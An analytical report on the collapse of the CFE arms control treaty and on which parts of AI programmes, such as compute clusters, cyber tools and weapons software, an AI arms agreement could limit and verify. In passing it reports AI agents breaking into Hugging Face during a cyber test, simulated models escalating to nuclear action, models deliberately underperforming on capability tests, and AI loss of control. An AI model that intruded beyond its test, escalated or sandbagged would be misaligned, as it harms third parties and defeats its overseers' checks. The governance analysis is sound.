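Graef sees a deeper cause. In his view, the arms control agreements of the 1990s were supposed to lead to a European order that suited everyone, and they lost their military importance once Russia and the West could not agree on Russia's place in it. This explains why small technical problems proved so hard to solve, but it leaves largely open which side could have acted differently.

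### From suspension to withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called an extraordinary conference of the parties and made six demands. These included lowering the total permitted holdings of NATO's members and bringing the adapted treaty into force, or at least applying it provisionally. None of the six won full support. President Vladimir Putin announced in July that Russia would suspend the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Moscow called the treaty anachronistic, according to TRT World's *Belarus suspends participation in European military treaty*. NATO offered a package in 2007 that combined progress on ratification with steps on Georgia and Moldova, but only after Putin's announcement.

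Russia stopped supplying detailed data, reporting changes and accepting inspections. As a sign of "good will", it still published totals for its holdings, but nobody could check them. The totals also did not show where the weapons were, which matters more than their number to anyone worried about a sudden attack.

NATO's members went on applying the whole treaty to Russia for nearly four years. In 2010 and 2011 the 30 parties and six newer NATO members tried to find a compromise, but again failed over Georgia and Moldova. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their data and admitting its inspectors, but kept applying the treaty among themselves and to the other parties. This mild response ended an arrangement in which only one side was open to inspection, but Russia lost only what it had already given up. Russia kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group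 until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea.

Putin began the legal process of withdrawal in May 2023. In its notice of 9 June, Russia gave three reasons: NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and actions such as transfers of conventional arms, by which it presumably meant Western weapons for Ukraine. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, had singled out Finland's accession to NATO and the prospect of American troops there. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary".

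| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Czechia | Suspends its obligations towards Belarus, according to Belarusian lawmakers |
| March 2023 | Poland | Stops applying the treaty towards Belarus |
| October 2023 | Belarus | Suspends the treaty towards Poland and Czechia |
| 7 November 2023 | Russia | Withdrawal takes effect |
| 7 December 2023 | United States | Suspension towards all other parties takes effect |
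| April 2024 | Germany | Suspension takes effect |
| May 2024 | Belarus | Suspends its participation altogether |
| July 2024 | Spain | Notifies the Netherlands of its suspension |
| December 2025 | Kazakhstan | Notifies the Netherlands of its suspension |

The last two entries come from the Dutch Treaty Database, which the Netherlands maintains as the treaty's depositary. Western governments relied on a treaty-law doctrine that releases a state when the circumstances on which it based its consent have fundamentally changed. In its notification to the other parties, Belgium named the invasion of Ukraine as the first such change. The United States made the same argument in a statement quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *USA suspends fulfillment of obligations under CFE Treaty from Dec 7*.

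Suspending the treaty, unlike withdrawing from it, lets a state return to it later. Turkey stressed that Europe still needed the treaty's principles, and some governments called their suspensions reversible. Poland suspended the treaty indefinitely and kept open the option of withdrawing. Several NATO members also planned to continue inspecting one another outside the treaty, partly to maintain their inspectors' skills.

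### Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014

Russia's war with Georgia began on the night of 7 August 2008, eight months after the suspension, when Georgian troops attacked Tskhinvali, the capital of South Ossetia. Russia already had peacekeepers there, and its army had just finished an exercise on the northern side of the Caucasus. Within days its armoured columns were deep inside Georgia. Whoever was to blame for the war, Russia showed it could launch a cross-border offensive with forces already in place or quickly made ready.

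The limits would hardly have stopped a Russian attack on Georgia. Georgia was entitled to 220 tanks, and the 1996 document allowed Russia 1,800 in the old flank zone, about eight times as many. The negotiators had set the flank limits to protect Turkey and Norway, whose alliance had thousands of tanks, so a force too small to threaten NATO could still overwhelm a country of four million people.

The seizure of Crimea in February and March 2014 fits the definition of a surprise attack even better. Russian troops from naval bases on the peninsula and special forces without insignia blocked Ukrainian garrisons, took over the regional parliament and met almost no armed resistance. They needed few tanks and no artillery barrage, so an agreement limiting tanks and artillery had almost no bearing on the result. The rule on host consent was relevant, because Ukraine had agreed to a Russian naval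 base and not to an occupation, but such a rule restrains only a government that chooses to obey it.

Russia gave tanks and guns to separatist forces in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine that summer and denied sending its own army. No government declared these weapons, much as nobody had claimed the weapons of the irregular forces around Nagorno-Karabakh in the 1990s.

### The invasion of 2022 and the old ceilings

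On 18 February 2022 Michael Carpenter, the American ambassador to the OSCE, estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, including separatists and internal security troops. According to Antena 3, a separate political agreement of July 1992 allowed Russia 1.45 million military personnel in the treaty area. By Carpenter's estimate, the invasion force was at most 13 per cent of that number.

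The comparison for tanks is rougher. Western officials counted about 120 battalion tactical groups around Ukraine, normally with about ten tanks each, or some 1,200 in total. Even if the true number was two and a half times as high, Russia attacked with fewer than half of the 6,400 tanks it was once entitled to keep west of the Urals. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that in early 2022 Russia had about 2,900 tanks in active army units across the whole country, including Siberia, and some 10,000 in storage. Russia would have been over its old limit only if about 3,500 of the stored tanks were also in Europe. Nobody outside Russia can be certain, because it had not let foreign inspectors check for more than 14 years.

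An attack on this scale was therefore possible within the ceilings. According to the DSnews columnist Yurii Vyshnevskyi (2026), the US State Department said when it announced the American suspension in 2023 that Russia was fighting with the forces the treaty was meant to limit. Russia did use the kinds of weapon the treaty covered, but it did not need more of them than the treaty would have allowed.

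The 1990 zones, centred on Germany, would not have helped much either. The Russian regions of Belgorod, Kursk and Voronezh, from which many of the columns set out, belonged to the Moscow military district. The negotiators had regarded this area as the deep rear, where tanks posed the least threat, but by 2022 it was the front line. The old flank zone included Crimea and the land around Rostov, so its limits might have restricted the southern part of the attack. In the north, Belarus had agreed to host the Russian troops, so the rule on host consent offered Ukraine no protection there.

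Another weakness was that the treaty limited how many weapons a country could hold but did not require it to hold any, so it could not stop a country from becoming weaker than its neighbours. Ukraine's entitlement at Tashkent had been 4,080 tanks, nearly two-thirds of Russia's. If both countries had used their full allowances, Ukraine would have had a respectable defence. But after thirty years of tight budgets, it had perhaps a quarter of its quota in service.

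The invasion was large-scale offensive action, but it was not a surprise attack of the sort NATO had feared, because the build-up took months and the American government published warnings from late 2021. Ukraine nevertheless declared a general mobilisation only on the day of the attack, leaving part of the warning time unused, and several NATO governments also doubted the warnings. The treaty's storage and zone rules had been designed to produce clear evidence early. In this case governments had clear evidence without those rules, and they still disagreed about whether Russia would attack.

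The offensive at first fell well short of its aims, and the columns sent towards Kyiv withdrew after five weeks. By the test NATO had set in 1988, the quick conquest of Ukraine with 190,000 troops was not really "a feasible option", but Putin thought it was. Limits on weapons cannot prevent a government from making that mistake, even when they remove the capability itself.

Russia could continue the war for years partly because it could draw on the equipment stocks that had worried Western governments in 1991. By the end of 2024, analysts working from photographs had identified more than 3,000 destroyed, damaged or captured Russian tanks, more than the active army had owned at the start. Russia replaced many of them from old depots, including some thousands of kilometres beyond the Urals. The treaty's limits did not apply east of the Urals, and over a long campaign that gap mattered more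 than any of the ceilings.

### Missiles, bombers and drones

Russia opened the invasion by launching more than a hundred missiles from the ground, ships and bombers, mostly at airfields, air defences and command posts. The treaty would have counted some of the aircraft, but not the missiles, their ground launchers or the ships. This part of the attack came closest to the old idea of a surprise strike, and it relied on weapons that the negotiators had left out or the mandate had excluded.

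Lippert (2024), in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, explains why ships and heavy bombers are awkward to include in such agreements. They can enter the treaty area fully equipped in a short time, or strike from outside it, while an armoured brigade may need days or weeks to cover the same distance. A limit that applies only within an area therefore does little to restrict weapons that can stay outside it until they are used. Lippert nonetheless thinks an agreement could count a country's entire bomber force, wherever it is based.

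He still considers the five categories the backbone of both NATO's and Russia's armies, and offensive in the sense that an army can mass them. The war supports this, at least for seizing territory. Missiles took no towns, and soldiers who advance on foot without armour suffer heavy losses. But the old categories no longer reflect a weapon's value well. Guided rockets fired from American HIMARS launchers have hit Russian command posts, depots and bridges far behind the front, yet the treaty counts each launcher as one artillery piece, the same as a towed howitzer from the 1940s.

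Drones have changed the balance between attack and defence. They help old guns hit their targets, which benefits both sides, but they also let a defender see and destroy armour long before it reaches the front line. Lippert notes that tanks seem to move less freely than before. In this defensive role, drones do some of what NATO in the 1980s hoped anti-tank missiles would do. Other drones fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations. An agreement that capped all drones would probably hurt a country defending a long front at least as much as an invader. Inspectors also could not count small drones, because they are so cheap and easy to make.

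### Limits that failed and limits that Russia ignored

Russian violations were only part of the reason the treaty collapsed. Russia breached the flank limits, kept troops in Georgia and Moldova without those countries' consent, refused inspections and armed separatists in the Donbas, all of which broke the treaty or the promises that went with it.

Even if Russia had observed every numerical limit and reporting rule until 23 February 2022, it would still have had enough legally held tanks close enough to the border to invade. It would have had to report the build-up and admit inspectors to the bases around Ukraine, which would have given Western governments better evidence, though they already had a good deal. Only the rule on host consent directly barred the attack, and obeying it would have meant not invading.

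The numerical limits fared better at their intended task, which was to stop either of the two alliances from overrunning the other. Russia has not attacked a NATO country, though the treaty deserves only part of the credit, since NATO's own forces and nuclear weapons also discourage such an attack. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025), who worked on the treaty as an adviser to the French delegation to the OSCE, credits it with eliminating more than 72,000 weapons and with over 5,500 inspections in twenty years. If those weapons had still existed in 2022, Russia would have had a larger army to draw on, but so would Ukraine.

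### Ukraine's decree of September 2026

Ukraine was slow to leave the treaty formally. Its foreign ministry announced on 28 July 2025 that Ukraine was suspending its obligations (Frolova, 2025, *Ukraine Withdraws From CFE Arms Treaty Amid Shift in Defense Strategy*). The ministry presented the move as the next step after Ukraine's suspension of the ban on anti-personnel mines, in a statement quoted in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Process to Exit CFE Treaty*. The legal steps followed more than a year later.

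On 25 September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree suspending the 1996 flank document, including its limit of 400 tanks in the Odesa region. Vyshnevskyi and Novyny.LIVE, a Ukrainian news site, both give that date, but Antena 3 gives 28 September. On 28 September Zelensky sent parliament two bills, one to suspend the CFE Treaty itself and one declaring that Ukraine does not intend to join certain related agreements. He could probably suspend the flank document without parliament because a president had approved it by decree in 1997, whereas parliament had ratified the treaty. On 3 October the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Ukraine was seeking to have the law adopted and would accept no limits on its ability to defend itself, according to Ukrinform, the state news agency.

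Vyshnevskyi calls it absurd that Ukraine kept itself bound by the treaty for years after its neighbours had stopped. But Graef found that Ukraine had in practice stopped applying it when the invasion began, so the decree changes little at the front and matters more as a signal about a peace settlement. Russia's flank limits were the first part of the treaty to break down, and thirty years later Ukraine began its own formal exit by suspending the treaty.

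### Proposals for limits after the war

Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 10 November in which European diplomats said they were open to reviving older arms control arrangements. These included limits on deploying certain missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Neither would restore CFE-style ceilings on weapons such as tanks, though missile limits would at least cover weapons that the CFE had left out.

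The timing had much to do with diplomacy. UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era agreements* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had raised new "frameworks" for European security agreed with Moscow. This alarmed European governments, which insisted on taking part and on a settlement in Ukraine first. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators were then meeting in Abu Dhabi. According to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times: Europe Ready to Discuss Missile Restrictions with Russia*, nobody had set a date for European talks with Russia on missiles or arms control, and it was unclear whether Russia would agree to any.

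Researchers have proposed more than governments have. Simonet suggests borrowing the CFE's definitions, categories, procedures and verification methods for a ceasefire in Ukraine. This would save negotiators years of argument over what counts as a tank. The main objection, which Sybiha's statement points to, is that limits on Ukraine would weaken the country that Russia attacked. A ceiling on Ukraine's forces would also do little good without one on the Russian forces nearby, and Russia has been reluctant to accept limits inside its own borders since 1993.

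The Global Governance Institute, a research group in Brussels, examined a wider agreement in *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* (2024). The agreement would treat NATO and Russia as two sides again, with lower limits along their common border and higher ones farther back. Zones could divide the territory of NATO countries as well as Russia's, which might address Russia's old complaint about unequal treatment. The paper also considers buffer zones and limits on drones, hypersonic missiles and long-range precision weapons.

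The paper describes a serious danger in returning to the national and territorial ceilings of 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are small and have small armies. If an agreement gave them low territorial ceilings but set no matching limits for the Russian regions opposite, Russia could legally mass its forces against them, while the ceilings kept their allies from sending reinforcements. This would make a surprise attack easier, even though the agreement was meant to prevent one.

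The two sides would also have to agree on a ratio, and the GGI paper predicts that both would ask for an advantage. Russia could point to its smaller economy and population, and NATO could point to the distance its reinforcements must travel. The paper argues that agreements like this usually confirm the existing balance, so NATO has little reason to give up a lead. The CFE is a partial exception because the Soviet Union gave up a very large lead, but it did so under a leader who wanted to change his country's relations with the West.

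Lippert proposes to make bargaining easier by replacing simple counts with a points system, similar to the scores American analysts used in the 1980s. An ordinary infantry soldier scores 1, and each weapon gets a value based on features such as range, accuracy and armour. Negotiators could then trade different kinds of weapon against each other and add new ones as they appear. He admits that the scoring involves a great deal of judgement. NATO and the Warsaw Pact avoided this kind of argument in 1989. An inspector can measure a gun's calibre with a tape, but would find it much harder to verify the quality of a thermal sight. A single total would also let a country exchange air defences for tanks, turning a defensive army into an offensive one without raising its score.

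## Which parts of an AI programme could be limited as attack-enabling

The CFE's negotiators had one kind of war in mind, an armoured offensive across Germany, and they chose which weapons to limit on that basis. Governments negotiating about AI have not agreed on which kind of attack they fear, and they would have to do so before they could identify the components of an AI programme that enable it.

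### What an attack with AI would be

A state could use AI to attack, for example by breaking into another country's power grid, or by choosing targets and steering drones in a war. It could also attempt a breakout, moving rapidly from compliance with a limit to the capability the limit was meant to prevent, and gain a large enough lead to coerce other states without attacking them. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), such a lead might grow quickly because a state with better AI can use it to develop still better AI and other technology, until the states behind find it practically impossible to catch up. The new technology could undermine their nuclear deterrents, and fear of this might push one of them to act first.

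A strike with AI models that a state already has is loosely comparable to a surprise attack by forces already in place. A breakout is closer to a long campaign, because it takes a lot of equipment and some time. The two may therefore call for different limits. A ceiling on new training would do little against a cyberattack next week, much as the CFE's overall ceilings did little against an attack within days.

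Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who built it and no government has decided to attack anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, sets out a draft treaty intended mainly to prevent this. By superintelligence, Scher and colleagues mean AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Limits on attack capability would cover loss of control only by accident. A government could keep every model out of its weapons and still train ever larger ones for medicine or business, and Scher and colleagues think the main risk comes from that training.

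The two dangers can overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. No government had ordered the break-in, but restrictions on the means of cyberattack might still have prevented it.

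### Four tests drawn from the CFE's choices

The negotiators never wrote down a general rule for choosing which weapons to limit, and AI researchers have said little about the CFE. The following tests are therefore inferred from what the treaty limits and leaves out.

- **An attacker needs it to operate at scale.** The treaty limits tanks and artillery, which can open a defended line, and leaves out rifles, which cannot.
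- **A defender needs it less.** Bridge-layers pass this test, and portable anti-tank missiles, which the treaty leaves alone, fail it.
- **Inspectors can count it.** They can measure a gun's calibre but could hardly keep track of its shells.
- **A state cannot replace it quickly.** An army that has scrapped thousands of tanks needs years of factory output to get them back.

No weapon on the CFE's list passes all four tests easily. Artillery is about as useful in defence as in attack, and inspectors had no specific duty to count bridge-layers. The negotiators accepted a weakness on one test if a weapon did well enough on the others, and negotiators on AI would have to do the same.

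### Applying the tests to AI

| Part of the programme | Needed for attack at scale? | Less useful in defence? | Countable? | Slow to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training clusters | Yes for a breakout, less so for a strike with existing models | No | Yes, if they are large | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Probably, for a fast breakout | No | Hardly | No, once a capable model exists |
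| Cyber-offensive models and their tools | Probably, for automated attacks on many targets | Only slightly | Hardly | No |
| Models built into weapons | For some kinds of strike | Depends on the weapon | The weapons yes, the software hardly | The weapons yes, the software no |

A training cluster is a large group of specialised chips linked to train one model together. Scher and colleagues note that frontier work takes thousands of these expensive chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, though clusters of fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

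Limits on clusters are harder to justify because clusters are also useful in defence. The same machines can train a model to find software flaws for people who want to repair them. Clusters also matter less for a strike than for a breakout. Once a state has a capable model, it needs chips only to run copies of it, and one large data centre could probably run many more than the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident.

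Automated AI research means using models to design and test better models. It is the part of a programme most likely to produce a sudden lead, but it involves very little that can be counted. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research directly and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The check weakens as models take over the work, because there are fewer people to interview.

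A ceiling on training would not cover automated research either. Aarne and Petrie point out that two states might train equally large models while one had far more chips. That state could use its surplus chips to run AI research assistants, find better algorithms and pull ahead without breaking the rule. They suggest capping the total computing power in data centres, which governments could check by tracking chips from the factory.

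A language model on its own only produces text, so to break into a network it needs software tools that let it run code, scan other machines and keep working for hours. These tools are the nearest thing in AI to a bridge-layer, but the comparison fails on the other tests. A company checking its own network needs much the same tools as an intruder, and a competent programmer can write new ones in days. The model itself is no easier to limit, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

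Militaries are building AI models into weapons and command systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. The programme also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the same strategy.

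Inspectors could count drones or missile launchers, but they could not see which AI model was inside. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are trying to break neural networks down into parts that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think the results would yet convince all experts.

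The risk of an unplanned war may be a better reason to limit models in command systems than their use in attack. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in a simulated world. All of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, but a 2025 study of twelve newer ones gave similar results.

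Of the candidates in the table, only large clusters are both countable and slow to replace. They also have the widest range of uses, so limiting them would affect hospitals and software companies as well as armies. Cyber tools and weapons software are more closely tied to an actual attack, but a state could hide them or restore them quickly.

### Telling military from civilian uses

The CFE's negotiators had trouble separating offensive weapons from defensive ones, but they could at least tell military equipment from civilian equipment. With AI, even the second distinction is difficult. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, use the term distinguishability for how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed separately, whether states deploy them differently,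 and how fast a state can convert one into the other.

Vaynman and Volpe combine distinguishability with a second property, integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need more inspection when distinguishability is low, but they can tolerate less of it when integration is high, because inspectors who come to check one limit may learn a good deal about everything else. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

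| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and helicopters: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons since 1969, drones since 2006: no agreements |

The CFE's five categories fall in the top right-hand corner. Vaynman and Volpe note that the treaty limited when and where inspectors could go, so that they could count tanks without learning too much about the rest of an army. They expect AI to fall in the bottom right-hand corner, which they call the "dead zone", and predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

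That prediction may be too firm, because their own history shows that the uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. Nobody had made these changes for the sake of arms control, but the Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

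States could try to produce a similar change deliberately by keeping military AI in separate, declared data centres. This would probably help less than the silos did, because an officer could copy a civilian model into a military facility in an afternoon, whereas a space rocket is hard to turn into a missile.

Vaynman and Volpe also leave out components, support equipment and the means of production, so their results have little direct bearing on chips. They expect most of these to be hard to distinguish and widely used, and write that no international agreements have limited them. The CFE's rule on bridge-layers is arguably a small exception, since a bridge-layer only supports other vehicles.

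*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies their idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, examined a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built on it and how people deploy it, and found problems with all four. A model for medical diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield, and a customer-service model could sort intelligence reports. Of the three main inputs, he thought military data and algorithms were hard to tell from civilian ones, and that computing power was the most promising input to limit.

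Limiting computing power also helps negotiators because, if a ceiling covered all large clusters, inspectors would not have to decide which are military. The CFE's parties took the same approach to interceptors and bombers, but their limit also covered aircraft that nobody had objected to.

### Limiting capability or limiting compute

Governments fear capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended networks. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit these directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Their draft treaty therefore limits training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, was trained with about three times that many.

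The 1989 mandate aimed to eliminate a capability, but the 1990 treaty limited numbers of weapons instead. A tank was roughly as capable in 1995 as in 1990, whereas better algorithms let developers reach a given level of AI capability with less compute every year.

Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty is a good precedent for a numerical limit but a weaker one for a limit on inputs, because it capped the size of the explosion rather than the amount of uranium in the bomb. Seismologists could measure the explosion from far away, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities from another country.

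An alternative is to test models after training and cap the results they may achieve. Aarne and Petrie think such caps would prevent a lead more reliably than caps on inputs, because they would take account of better algorithms. Governments would need tests that a determined cheat could not fool, and a state that wanted to keep a powerful model would have a strong reason to make it perform badly. States whose models had equal test results could also differ in power, since a state with more chips could run many more copies.

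Timing is another difficulty. Workers can cut up surplus tanks while inspectors watch, but by the time a test shows that a model is too dangerous, the model already exists, and inspectors may never know whether they have found every copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop training before it produces such a model. Once one exists, they argue, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would take much more intrusive checks.

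The draft starts from a general ban and would let officials exempt activities they judge safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It would also allow smaller training runs that use methods from an approved list. A new and unforeseen use would therefore stay prohibited until somebody approved it, whereas the CFE left a new type of weapon free of limits unless it fitted one of the treaty's definitions.

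### Guarantees that a system can only defend

Aarne and Petrie make a more ambitious proposal, to fit AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been used for without seeing the details, and could stop the chip from running certain kinds of work. States might eventually use such hardware to show that a military system was configured for defence only.

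Their example is a drone controlled by a language model or a successor. The model might understand what people ordinarily mean by "offense" and "defense", and its owners could train it to refuse to take part in an attack. Other states could then use the hardware to verify that this model, and no other, was flying the drone. If this worked, it would achieve something the CFE never attempted, because two states could have any number of identical drones and neither could use them to invade.

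Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report, and they raise some of the difficulties themselves, such as whether a strike on missile launchers in enemy territory counts as defence. They hope that a model could at least recognise the conquest of another country as an attack, but even that depends on whose territory the model thinks the land is. Russia claims Crimea, which it seized in 2014, so a drone trained by Russia to defend Russian territory might fight to keep it. A Ukrainian drone trained to refuse all offensives might refuse to help take it back.

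The model would also depend on its owner for information. Aarne and Petrie make this point about hacking, where a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Neither the model nor the chip can reliably distinguish the two. A government planning an invasion could similarly give its drones false data on who fired first. A trusted outsider could supply the facts instead, but Aarne and Petrie note that this would give the outsider a great deal of power.

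A government might also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one during a war. Aarne and Petrie leave open how engineers could prevent this, and how other states could check that they had done so without learning too much about the weapon. How well the guarantee meets the test of slow replacement would depend on how firmly the chip is attached to the drone.

Simpler rules would be easier for hardware to enforce. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that stop working if someone moves them too far from a fixed landmark, or if a trusted authority refuses to renew their licence. Other chips could run only approved models, or could block large training runs without permission. None of these rules requires a machine to distinguish attack from defence. They control where chips are, who uses them and how much they do, which is much closer to what the CFE did with tanks.

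### Evidence from cyber models in 2026

Companies have faced this problem before governments. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-6 Astra, broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI considered Astra much better at cyber tasks than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was being especially careful after the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It had paused Astra a month earlier under its own safety rules but went ahead with the release (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

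OpenAI gave its strongest functions only to users it trusted, rather than trying to build separate models for defence and attack. This fits Aarne and Petrie's argument that malice usually lies in how someone uses a result, not in the computation. It also suggests that a leading developer had not found a reliable way to make a purely defensive product, despite strong commercial reasons to sell one.

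The selected testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities, so the model must still be able to attack. The restriction depends on OpenAI's control over access. An outside customer cannot lift it, but anyone who obtained the weights might be able to.

The restriction limits defenders as well as attackers. It gives the selected defenders time to repair their systems first, which is useful if they are chosen well. But a small hospital or water company outside the selected group faces the same intruders as a large bank and has fewer people to keep them out.

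### Whether one state's restraint could bind a rival

OpenAI's restriction was a company's rule about its own customers. If the American government made the same rule law for every American developer, hackers working for a rival state would find it harder to use American models, and developers would have more reason to guard their models' weights against theft. The law would not stop the rival from training its own model, or the American government from using Astra's full abilities.

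Other states would therefore see little reason to feel safer. Beijing might see a rule that kept the strongest cyber functions for approved American users as a way of reserving a weapon rather than as restraint. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Limits on access alone would probably gain even less time, because development would continue.

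Gorbachev's unilateral cuts had more effect on his opponents because NATO could watch his tanks leave, and a tank that had been cut up could not be used again. But outsiders cannot see a company's access rule, and the company can reverse it by changing a setting.

Access limits could bind a rival if both sides adopted them and each could check the other. The hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe might make this possible. A data centre's owner could prove that it had run only certain models with their protections against misuse switched on, or could accept a restriction for a fixed period that the owner couldn't lift early. Aarne and Petrie think states might begin such checks informally, to build confidence, and turn them into an agreement later. But the proof would cover only the chips that had the hardware. A state could obey the rule in its declared data centres and keep an unrestricted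 copy of the model at another site, which might not need to be very large to support a cyberattack.

### Selective limits or a general cap

The best argument for selective limits is that governments might accept them. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a sovereignty guarantee, in which a state promises not to develop or deploy capabilities that threaten others, such as a way to destroy their nuclear forces, but keeps most of the benefits of AI, and a balance-of-power guarantee, in which it gives up the chance to get far ahead. They expect leading states to much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, and no agreement will work without those states. A general cap would also stop work that has nothing to do with war, and might leave defenders without tools they need. The CFE was selective, and it would probably have failed if it had tried to limit everything.

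However, a selective limit covers only dangers its drafters can name. Aarne and Petrie observe that new technologies could threaten nuclear deterrents in ways nobody has yet thought of. By the time such a technology appeared, the states that had accepted a sovereignty guarantee might be too far behind to demand anything better. These states therefore have good reason to insist on a general limit early, while they still have some bargaining power. The Soviet Union was in a similar position over aircraft in 1989. It would have been unwise to accept limits on tanks alone and hope that NATO would discuss its air forces later.

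Scher and colleagues make a related case against relying on defence. They concede that the world may eventually be able to protect its important computer systems against AI, but they expect a period in which models can attack those systems before anyone has finished fixing them. For some weapons, perhaps biological ones, a good defence may never be practical. Selective access, of the kind OpenAI adopted, could shorten that period for the defenders it includes. It could not eliminate the period for everyone, and it would not help if a developer chose not to restrict access.

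How a government weighs these arguments should depend on the attack it fears. Against a breakout, the general cap has the stronger case, because the danger comes from the size of the lead, almost any improvement in AI may add to it, and large clusters are the one part of the programme that is both countable and slow to replace. A cap on clusters would do much less against cyberattacks with models that already exist. Rules on access and tools address those attacks more directly, but a rival cannot check them, so at present they work mainly as domestic safety measures. For weapons, Hickey suggests limits on particular platforms, which inspectors could at least count. A ceiling on armed drones would be crude, but inspectors would not need to know what software the drones carried.

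The CFE's negotiators combined broad ceilings on the main weapons with a narrow rule for bridge-layers. A similar AI agreement would rely mostly on a general ceiling on computing power. Negotiators could add narrower rules for cyber tools or weapons as verification improved. Until then, those rules would protect a state only from rivals willing to follow them.

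## Ceilings, locations and warning time in an AI agreement

Governments that agreed to limit computing power would still have to decide how much each side could have, where it could be located, how much could be ready for use and how large a share one country could hold. The CFE's negotiators settled these questions for tanks, but applying their answers to chips and data centres relies largely on inference. A tank took days to reach the front, whereas people can use a chip from the other side of the world, and better software makes the same chip more useful every year.

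### What a ceiling would count

The CFE's ceilings applied to stocks of weapons. An AI agreement could limit the stock of chips or the number of operations in a single training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from regulatory proposals: 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a run. A cluster at the first limit, working at full speed, could reach the second in about 28 hours. If an agreement limited only the size of runs, a country could own any number of such clusters and use them continuously on permitted work.

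The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in common training formats, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²². The limit on unmonitored chips therefore makes the ban hard to evade but does little to prevent unapproved runs just above 10²².

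Countries can adopt the same limit on training runs without agreeing on what each already has. An equal ceiling on chips would require unequal cuts, as the CFE's ceilings did. This time the United States would probably have to give up the most, and China could use NATO's 1988 argument that the side with more should cut more.

### A ceiling that loosens by itself

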